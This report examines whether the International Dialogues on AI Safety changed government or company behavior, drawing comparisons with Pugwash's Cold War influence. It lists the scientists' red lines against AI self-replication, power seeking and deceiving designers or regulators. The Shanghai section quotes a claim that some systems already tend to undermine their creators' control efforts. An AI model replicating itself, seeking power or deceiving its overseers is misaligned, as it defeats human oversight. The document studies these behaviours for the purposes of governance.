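# What Scientists' Dialogues on AI Safety Have Changed in Government and Company Behavior

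## The dialogues, who took part and what they asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where senior computer scientists from China and the West discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what governments and companies should do to prevent one. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the series in 2023. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Russell is a professor at UC Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and the participants signed a joint statement each time.

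Participants' requests range from compulsory registration of powerful models to a rule that a third of AI research money should go to safety. They also drew up "red lines", things an AI system must never do or be used for. No government or company is obliged to follow any of these proposals. Judging whether any did, and separately whether the dialogues were the reason, requires knowing who asked whom for what.

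### Why scientists from rival countries meet

One argument for talking to a rival's scientists is that sharing some safety knowledge gives the rival little advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on aviation safety information and standards. Experts may also have to agree before states can. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how a treaty restricting the most capable AI systems might work, recommends asking American and Chinese experts which risks they believe in, and predicts that dialogue would speed up consensus. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong suggests that scientists could work out what evidence a developer should produce before releasing a system, and how outsiders could check it without seeing trade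 secrets.

There is a precedent too. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places IDAIS in the line of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. (Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so this is a friendly comparison.)

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Track II talks involve only private experts, who can float ideas freely because nothing they say binds a state. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, classes the Oxford and Beijing statements as Track II work and credits such initiatives with having informed official negotiations. That causal claim needs testing. The Track II label fits IDAIS only roughly. The scientists draft their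 statement among themselves, but at three of the five meetings they then presented it to officials or policymakers, which is closer to Track 1.5.

National-security experts hold separate talks on a different subject. Most IDAIS participants build or study AI systems, and most of their requests concern what a model must not be able to do, how to test it and who checks the result. Former diplomats, retired officers and arms-control scholars tend to discuss how states use AI in weapons or in a crisis. Their best-known dialogue is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, whose participants connect it with a 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons. Security experts usually have closer ties to ministries and ask for narrower things, so if their talks influenced governments and the scientists' talks did not, the difference could help explain what makes a request succeed. This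 report considers both kinds of dialogue because looking at only one could credit it with changes the other brought about.

Other efforts overlap with these. The Singapore Consensus brings scientists together to agree on research priorities, and began with the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public appeal to governments for an international agreement. In July 2025, the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, and groups from Oxford and Tsinghua hosted a closed workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

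The Safe AI Forum is the organization behind IDAIS. Its stated mission is "to drive global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks". Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the Oxford meeting and then co-founded the Forum. It operated inside the American non-profit FAR.AI until the second half of 2024, as FAR.AI recounts in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, and has been independent since. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on the literature about Track II diplomacy to advise organizers of such events, which they considered a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

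### Oxford, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The organizers published the statement on October 31, the day before governments gathered for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Nineteen people signed, four of them based in China. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which includes the full text, mentions no session with officials. But the organizers said they wanted to inform talks between governments, and the timing suggests they meant the Bletchley summit. A few signatories had worked in government, including Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence.

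The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives, because regulators did not know which models existed. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centers, track AI incidents, and subject developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) to independent audits of their security and their models' safety. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, risk-management policies and predictions of how their systems would behave.

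The signatories then called for red lines, but did not say what the lines were. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it and all its copies down immediately, and governments would cooperate to make sure this remained possible. Developers would have to show "to regulators' satisfaction" before deployment that their systems would not cross the lines. For the most advanced models, they would have to start showing this during training.

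They asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The Chinese text is slightly stronger than the English in places. The English says AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese says it will. The Chinese version also says that developers make their demonstration to obtain the regulator's approval, which sounds more like a licensing system. These differences matter when comparing a statement with a later law, since a Chinese official would presumably have worked from the Chinese text.

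### Beijing, March 2024

Five months later, the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, hosted the second meeting on March 10 and 11. The new signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar; and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. (The organizers count Hinton among the attendees, but the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) describes a July 2025 trip as his first to China, so he presumably joined remotely.) Senior people at three Chinese companies also signed: the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance, and the chief executive of the safety company RealAI.

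On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release does not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm at a meeting with visiting Turing Award winners requires little commitment.

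IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the definitions that were missing at Oxford. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive. It has five entries:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should have the ability to copy or improve itself unless humans have explicitly approved and are helping. The ban covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.
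- **Power seeking.** No system should act in ways that "unduly increase" how much power and influence it has.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be capable of carrying out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses" or harm on a similar scale.
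- **Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, while the power-seeking line concerns what it does. A model that could copy itself without permission would therefore cross a line even if it never tried. A developer who tests only for ability, or only for behavior, checks only part of the list. The lines also use words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" instead of numerical thresholds, so a government could adopt the language without giving up much, and a company could say in good faith that it has not crossed any line. The signatories recognized this problem and asked for methods that would turn the lines into working tests before there was a meaningful risk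 of crossing them.

Much of the enforcement plan carries over from Oxford. It again calls for registration, now of training runs as well as models, with a threshold that governments could set by computing power or by capability. It still places the burden of proof on developers and asks them for one third of the budget. The plan also adds a trade condition, under which access to global markets would depend on whether a country's own regulation met a common standard, "as determined by an international audit". The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions with powers of enforcement. This is the most demanding plan in the series, since it would need a body that did not exist and the consent of states that were then restricting each other's technology.

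### Venice, September 2024

The third meeting, co-hosted by the Berggruen Institute in early September 2024, was about how to enforce the red lines set in Beijing. The signatories now included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic; and Ong Chen Hui, an official at Singapore's media and technology regulator. The scientists drafted the text and then presented it to a group of policymakers and other experts. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), refers to "former heads of state". In the same release, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policy. He did not name any law or official, and as a founder of the series he is not a neutral source.

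IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to cooperate on AI safety and keep it separate from their competition over AI capabilities. It also asks them to adequately fund their AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks) and to keep holding summits. It makes three further proposals.

One proposal is to prepare for emergencies. Each state would give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would draw up a global contingency plan together. An international body would make sure they all adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, incident reporting and "tripwires" (signs of danger agreed in advance).

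The signatories also described a safety assurance framework in which authorities set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing is enough for models below these thresholds, but the developer of a model above them must submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe, as engineers already do in other safety-critical fields. Independent auditors check the developer's claims before release, and monitoring continues afterward. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. The signatories described the framework as a stricter version of companies' existing voluntary policies, in which developers set their own thresholds.

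The remaining proposal is for research on verification. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into global funds for methods that let one state check a developer's safety claims, and perhaps one day another state's, without exposing confidential information. Possible tools include audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips. The proposal no longer includes the one-third figure and instead calls for the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, which is vague enough that almost any amount could qualify.

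### Shanghai, July 2025

From July 22 to 25, 2025, the Safe AI Forum met in Shanghai with two local partners, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, just before China's flagship AI conference opened there. The signatories included Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists Bowman of Anthropic and Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Wei may be the most significant name because CAICT, a government research academy, advises on policy, helps write technical standards and promotes the safety commitments that Chinese AI companies have signed.

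The tone had changed. Earlier signatories had mostly described dangers to come, as Concordia AI points out, while those in Shanghai wrote that some existing systems already show a "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Geopolitechs gives the fullest summary of the three requests that followed:

- Developers should run thorough internal checks and obtain third-party assessments before deployment, including simulated attacks on the model. If a model reaches a critical threshold, such as being able to help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, they should disclose the risk to the authorities.
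- The international community should define verifiable red lines and set up a technically capable body that brings national AI safety agencies together to share information and standardize tests.
- Scientists and developers should invest in systems that are safe by design, instead of adding protections later.

According to this summary, the request to developers is milder than the one made in Venice. Developers would tell the authorities about a dangerous capability but would not need anyone's approval. Neither Geopolitechs nor the organizers mention registration or a share of the budget.

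Afterward, the scientists took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Around the same time, Hinton met separately with Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member, and with a vice minister of science and technology. The official readouts mention safety in general terms and, as Concordia AI notes, do not specify which risks were discussed.

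The scientists have twice presented a new statement to senior Chinese officials. The organizers' accounts describe no similar session with serving American officials, and nobody whom IDAIS lists with OpenAI, Google or Meta signed any of the first four statements. If the dialogues had an effect, it is easier to trace to the Chinese government and Chinese companies than to the US government.

### London, April 2026

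The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society on April 17–19, 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all four founders took part. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from late May, includes the statement in English and Chinese. Neither account mentions an audience of officials or executives.

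The subject was now misuse by non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, and the term "red line" does not appear. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow. They asked states to recognize this as a common threat and commit to preventing it, and said "the US and China in particular" had a special responsibility. The choice of threat looks deliberate, or at least convenient, because both governments want to keep criminals from shutting down their hospitals and can say so without admitting that their own companies might lose control of a system.

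The strongest request on cyberattacks is for governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where needed, a delay, and to put these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Delay matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their files and the developer cannot take them back. Developers are also asked to give vetted defenders early access to new models, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and to verify the identity of users of the most dangerous capabilities. The requests to governments are to harden critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to test models, and exchange threat information across borders.

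The biological requests are similar, though some are specific to the field. The signatories asked developers of open-weight models to filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They wanted authorities to get early access to models that might help someone build a pathogen, under graded oversight like the safety levels that laboratories already use. They also asked governments to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, which they called an immediate priority.

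The English and Chinese texts also describe the stakes differently, with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

### Requests by meeting

Throughout the dialogues, the signatories address their requests mainly to governments. But in the Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts, they name no ministry or bill and set no deadline. That makes the requests easy to endorse, but it also means that if a later law resembles one of them, readers can't tell from the text whether this is a coincidence.

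| Meeting | Request | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies | Governments |
| | Monitor large data centers and track AI incidents | Governments |
| | Require independent audits and disclosure of risk assessments | Governments, for frontier developers to comply with |
| | Define red lines and maintain the capacity to shut down systems that cross them | Governments |
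| | Show regulators that systems will not cross the lines | Developers |
| | Spend at least one third of AI research budgets on safety | Leading developers; government agencies in the same proportion |
| Beijing, 2024 | Keep AI systems from crossing five defined red lines | Governments and developers |
| | Register models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold | Governments |
| | Make market access depend on regulation that passes an international audit | Governments |
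| | Create multilateral institutions with enforcement powers | Governments |
| | Demonstrate that systems will not cross the lines | Developers |
| | Invest at least one third of AI research budgets in safety | Developers and government funders |
| | Build a stronger international network for safety research | Scientists |
| Venice, 2024 | Fund AI safety institutes and continue the summits | States |
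| | Set up domestic authorities for AI incidents and a global contingency plan | States |
| | Create an international body to coordinate registration, disclosure and tripwires | States |
| | Submit a safety case for models above set thresholds | Developers |
| | Mandate testing and independent audits before deployment, and ensure monitoring afterward | States |
| | Pay for global research on safety and verification | States, philanthropists, companies and experts |
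| Shanghai, 2025 | Test models internally and through third parties; disclose critical capabilities to the authorities | Frontier developers |
| | Agree on verifiable red lines and create a coordinating body | International community |
| | Invest in systems that are safe by design | Scientists and developers |
| London, 2026 | Commit to preventing the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities | States, the US and China in particular |
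| | Harden critical infrastructure | Governments |
| | Set cyber thresholds for testing and delayed release in a legal compact | Governments and developers |
| | Build domestic capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks | Leading AI jurisdictions |
| | Give defenders early access and restrict dangerous capabilities to verified users | Developers, with government support |
| | Share information on AI-enabled cyber threats across borders | Governments, with industry |
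| | Filter dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models | Developers and researchers |
| | Coordinate mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis | Governments and expert communities |

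## How influence can be shown, and what Cold War scientists' talks changed

When a government adopts a rule that a group of scientists requested a year earlier, the scientists may have persuaded it, or both may have reacted to the same event, such as the release of an alarming model. Officials may also have drafted the rule before the scientists met. The government may even have influenced the scientists, because a participant who advises a ministry knows its plans and may write them into the joint statement. In each case, an outside observer sees a statement followed by a rule that resembles it.

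Statistics are little help in showing whether scientists' talks influenced governments. Rani Martin, who published a case study of the best-known Cold War dialogue in 2022, points out that the conditions that let such talks happen also affect whether governments reach agreements. If relations are improving, scientists will meet more and states will sign more agreements, whether or not the meetings have any effect. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct individual decisions from documents and testimony, which is slower.

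Private talks make influence harder to show, partly by design. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of Track II talks and can pick up some of the ideas or walk away. Edelman considers this a strength, and adds that officials rarely have time for long dialogues and studies of their own, so they have a motive to borrow. But if officials would keep quiet about borrowing an idea, their silence is only weak evidence against influence and no evidence for it, since they would be silent either way.

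### Four grades of evidence

It helps to sort the evidence for each supposed effect into four grades.

| Grade | Evidence | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | No later policy or practice contains what the dialogue asked for | A law, standard, treaty or company policy that contains the request |
| Textual match | A later policy contains what the dialogue asked for, but no record links the two | A participant, host or funder who says that the dialogue led to the policy |
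| Claimed influence | Only participants, hosts or funders say that the dialogue mattered | A letter, drafting note, set of minutes or public statement in which a decision-maker or official names the dialogue as a source |
| Documented influence | A decision-maker or an official record names the dialogue as a source of the decision | Nothing ranks higher, but an earlier draft of the policy could undo the case |

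In an invented example, scientists from several countries ask governments to make developers report, within 72 hours, any model that copies itself to another computer without permission. A year later no government or company has such a rule, so the request has left no trace. Then a ministry publishes a regulation with the same duty and deadline. This is quite a good textual match, because 72 hours is a specific number. But European data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report a breach, so the scientists and the ministry may both have copied the deadline from there.

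Next, one of the scientists tells a newspaper that she explained the proposal to a vice minister over dinner. This is now a case of claimed influence. She may be right, but she and the foundation that paid for the meeting would probably believe it even if it weren't true. Finally, the ministry releases its drafting notes, which list the scientists' statement as the source of the reporting rule, and the influence is documented. If the same file held a draft of the rule from before the meeting, the claim of influence would fail despite the scientist's account.

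The grades measure how good the evidence is, not how large or useful the effect was, so an important conversation that nobody wrote down can rank below a trivial footnote. The order of the grades isn't strict either. People sometimes claim influence without pointing to any policy, as Ya-Qin Zhang did after the Venice meeting, and such a claim deserves less weight than one backed by a matching text.

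*Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), published by the London think tank Chatham House, argues for talks between scientists because talks led by states cannot escape politics. It says that scientists work from evidence and admit uncertainty more readily than politicians do, and that their meetings can include more countries. Its examples are the UN's climate panel, the international AI safety report that Yoshua Bengio leads, and the 2024 dialogue in Beijing. These examples only partly support the argument. Governments set up the climate panel themselves, and the Beijing meeting shows that scientists from rival states can talk, but it doesn't show that their talks change policy.

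The same article warns that scientists can bring their own political bias, and that policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" independent experts. A government that has already made up its mind may cite a famous scientist to make its decision look neutral. An official citation therefore proves only that officials knew of the dialogue and found it useful to mention. Usually nobody can say with confidence whether they would have decided differently without the dialogue.

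### Routes from a meeting to a decision

Talks influence policy most directly when a participant advises a leader. According to *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, slides by the Cornell political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2023), an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960 included Jerome Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger, who all went on to advise presidents. Diaries, memoirs and minutes can reveal this kind of influence, but not when the advice was given in a private conversation that no one recorded.

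A dialogue can also give officials a shared vocabulary. Participants agree on what a term means, and officials later use it in negotiations. The term is easy to find in transcripts, but that doesn't show it came from the dialogue. Officials could have picked it up from a journal, or could be using the other side's terms as a tactic. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), a history of the Cold War scientists' meetings, borrows a distinction between direct influence on policy and indirect influence on "the climate of opinion in which policy is made". Shared vocabulary is mostly indirect influence. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence too.

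Anyone can check whether a government borrowed from a text by comparing the documents. Unusual details that appear in both are the best evidence, because a long list of sensible measures will resemble many laws even if their drafters never read it.

Dialogues on AI safety can influence companies through their employees, a route that the Cold War lacked. States built nuclear weapons, whereas AI, as Edelman notes, is largely a private invention. Company employees can sign a statement, as staff of Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Anthropic have done, and then argue for it at work. A later change in company policy would be consistent with this kind of influence, but the company may have let its employees sign because it already agreed.

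### The 1963 test ban

The IDAIS statement from Beijing cites Cold War cooperation as a precedent, and the Pugwash conferences are the obvious case to check. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The scientists came as individuals and aimed to influence governments, keep scientists in contact and educate the public.

By 1962 the talks on banning nuclear tests were stuck on underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union did not want foreigners looking around. At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in early September, the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney suggested automatic seismic stations that would need no staff. (Penney had led the building of Britain's atomic bomb, so this was hardly an idea from outsiders.)

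About three weeks later, the Soviet leader named both scientists and the conference in a letter to President Kennedy (Khrushchev, 1962, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*). He wrote that the suggestion "can be accepted if this would make it easier to reach an agreement", and offered two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear state, plus others near their borders. He also cited the American participants' approval to press Kennedy: "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement."

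Kennedy discussed the letter with two former ambassadors to Moscow the next day. In the White House recording that Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues transcribed in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, one of them, Charles Bohlen, wonders whether Khrushchev has mentioned such stations before. Kennedy brings up Pugwash and asks whether the offer isn't just the traditional Soviet position. In his October 8 reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy agreed that the conference had produced "some interesting suggestions", but he wanted many more stations and a number of on-site inspections because instruments would leave some explosions in doubt.

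This is about as clear as documented influence gets, because a head of government made an offer and told his rival where he had found the idea. The idea also suited him, since unmanned stations would answer American doubts while keeping most inspectors out. The letters went through a secret channel, so a researcher in 1963 could have read neither and could have reported only claimed influence.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 5, 1963 does not include the stations, however. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits underground tests, the only ones the stations were supposed to monitor. Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy no fewer than about five, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The proposal thus had documented influence on the Soviet negotiating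 position but not on the treaty's final text, so anyone who claims that a dialogue had influence has to specify which decision it influenced.

Burr and Montford's history describes many other causes of the treaty. An American test in 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout and made atmospheric testing a public scandal. Kennedy feared that China and a dozen or more other countries would get the bomb, and Khrushchev worried about West Germany. After the Cuban missile crisis both leaders were keener to agree, and secret messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 revived the talks. The United States had already suggested the basic bargain, a ban limited to the same three environments, in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

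Wiesner, by then Kennedy's science adviser, gave a similar account in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*. He thought that the missile crisis created the conditions for an agreement, and that domestic opponents on both sides prevented a full ban. He said the exact number of inspections "really didn't matter" because most of his colleagues doubted that anyone would ever carry one out. If he was right, the obstacle was political, and better seismographs could not have saved the full ban.

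Scientists can claim some of the credit for raising concern about fallout. Kraft and colleagues describe Pugwash as an important early forum for discussing radiation's effects on human health, while officials were still offering reassurance. But protesters, journalists and politicians were warning about fallout too, so Pugwash's own influence is hard to isolate.

There is also reason to doubt that scientists act independently of their governments when they meet. Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Soviet and American scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and how to interpret data at a technical conference linked to the official test ban talks in the late 1950s. Those scientists were working for official delegations, which probably worsened the split. Khrushchev's respect for scientific agreement did not last long. After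 the talks on inspections failed, he complained to the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favored inspections were government employees trying to get spies into the Soviet Union. Within months he had both used scientists and blamed them, much as Chatham House warns.

### The 1972 missile defense treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. It at first allowed each side two sites, too few to protect a whole country. The reasoning was that if one side builds a shield, the other can build more missiles to overwhelm it, which speeds up the arms race. A country with a shield also has more reason to strike first in a crisis, because its defenses would then face only the weakened retaliation of a damaged enemy. American scientists had worked out this counterintuitive argument by the early 1960s, but many of their Soviet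 counterparts saw no reason to give up a means of defense.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista argues that American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds at Pugwash and related meetings, and that the Soviet scientists then helped persuade their government. On this account, the scientists mattered mainly as teachers. In a later essay, part of Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), he describes how hard the Americans had to work to change those minds. He also cites Emanuel Adler's 1992 article on "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. Adler traces the idea of arms control from such a community in the United States into international politics.

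Martin's case study tests each step of this argument, and the first step is well supported. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply skeptical. Later that year he was more receptive to the argument, and two Americans who knew him before and after the change credited the informal meetings in between. At a 1967 conference a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favor of limits, a military official from his own delegation spoke against them, and their dispute reached political leaders. That December, Soviet officials sat in on a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. The treaty followed in 1972, eight years after the first recorded change of mind.

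The link from the scientists to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, is much weaker. Evangelista used the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, but they held less than one might hope, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Martin reports very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to the leadership. But they had the connections to do so, and Soviet policymaking was so secretive that the lack of records is only weak evidence that they didn't.

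Evangelista did find a report that he considers particularly valuable, written in September 1972 by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban, the ABM Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Although the report comes from a state archive and looks like an official record, it is claimed influence because, as Evangelista notes, Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support for his group. Participants and funders write very similar reports today.

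Other explanations for the treaty are at least as simple. Brezhnev wanted an arms control success. His technical advisers may have concluded that missile defenses did not work, in which case he gave up very little. Soviet leaders also heard the argument against defenses from American officials, and may have repeated it only to make negotiation easier.

Martin considers it about equally likely that the leaders had already lost faith in the technology or that the scientists' arguments were crucial. She still treats the case as a "big win" for Track II diplomacy. A commenter objected that these judgments are inconsistent, which seems right, since even odds that the arguments were crucial are weak grounds for calling the case a win. Replying to another reader, Martin made the narrower claim that the discussions were probably not necessary for the treaty, but that if they had an effect, it was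 to make the Soviet side willing to propose extensive limits.

Some testimony is more favorable. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky 2019), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, summarizes a survey of the scholarship by the historian Paul Rubinson. People closely involved in negotiating both treaties credited Pugwash directly. Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, a founder of the conferences, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. A negotiator's testimony is stronger evidence than a Pugwash participant's, unless the negotiator also took part in Pugwash. Gorbachev was a decision-maker, but his remark concerns his general outlook, and he made it to someone likely to welcome it.

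Many observers consider the activists' influence negligible, as the publisher of *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges in its description of the book. Kraft and colleagues cite critics who saw scientists campaigning for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. That charge is too sweeping, but governments did try to steer the talks. Evangelista and colleagues recount that China controlled its Pugwash delegation to pursue state interests, and that in the early 1960s the US State Department barred some government advisers from holding separate meetings with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices.

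### Conditions that mattered

Pugwash is famous because people think it worked, so it indicates what scientists' talks can do at their best but is weak evidence of how they usually turn out. Even so, the two treaties suggest several things to look for in the AI dialogues.

Scientists' influence depends partly on their access to leaders. Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists were respected enough to reach the leadership, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. Officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs", according to the Physics Today reviewer of *Unarmed Forces*. For a statement on AI safety, having a signatory who can talk to the decision-maker matters more than having one with a Turing Award.

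The proposals also helped the leaders with problems they had. Khrushchev needed a way around inspectors, and Brezhnev wanted an agreement. Martin calls this a window of opportunity, but found no evidence that the Pugwash discussions of missile defense generated new policy ideas. The discussions moved an existing argument from one country to the other. None of these successes involved asking a government to give up a lot at a time when it wasn't looking for such a measure.

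Most of the persuasion seems to have happened between the big conferences, in informal visits and small study groups where people came to trust each other. In 1957 scientists from the two sides had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy, but Chinese and American experts now have many ways to talk, as Evangelista points out, so each meeting is less special. It is also harder to credit any one dialogue with persuading people who could have heard the same idea at several others.

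Influence can also take years to appear. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and the ABM Treaty came fifteen years after it. IDAIS is three years old, so a request that has had no visible effect may still succeed, although the scientists who made it believe they have less than fifteen years to act on AI.

Some conditions were outside the scientists' control. Evangelista lists rough military parity, the cost of the arms race and "linkage", where an unrelated dispute blocks cooperation, as the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan threatened to do. Disputes over trade, the South China Sea and Xinjiang could now do the same between the United States and China. The Soviet economy was also smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, which made restraint attractive. China's economy, by contrast, has been growing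 relative to America's. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow scientific advice if the security establishment objected.

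## Comparing the statements with later laws and international texts

Outside China, the official texts that most resemble the scientists' requests are a ministerial statement from Seoul, the EU's code of practice for AI developers, laws in California and New York, and two American executive orders. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites several of these alongside IDAIS as signs that red lines are gaining support, but it doesn't show that one text led to another.

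### Registration and the 2023 executive order

The Oxford request for registration of powerful models shows that a match can be misleading, because American rules required something very similar. Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), required the commerce secretary to make companies report "on an ongoing basis" about any powerful model they were training or planning to train. Companies had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), how those weights were protected, and how the model performed in safety tests.

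Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

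Several Oxford requests have a counterpart in the order. The signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centers and developers to share risk assessments. The order required owners of large data centers to report them and developers to share test results. Its list of dangers to test for includes "self-replication", which became a red line in Beijing five months later.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, the day before IDAIS published its statement. The scientists had met earlier that month, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so someone could in theory have passed their ideas to the White House before the signing. But the White House had said in July that it was preparing an order, and the drafting was probably nearly finished by the time they met.

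A common source is more likely. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), a paper whose lead author was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed "registration and reporting requirements" to give regulators "visibility" into the development of frontier models. The Oxford signatories also supported registration because it would give governments "visibility", and two of them, Elizabeth Seger and Fynn Heide, worked at the same center as Anderljung.

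If Biden had signed his executive order on AI a month later, after the scientists' statement instead of before it, the order would look like one of the dialogues' biggest successes. A researcher could have found similar clauses published a short time apart, and nothing in the texts to suggest another explanation.

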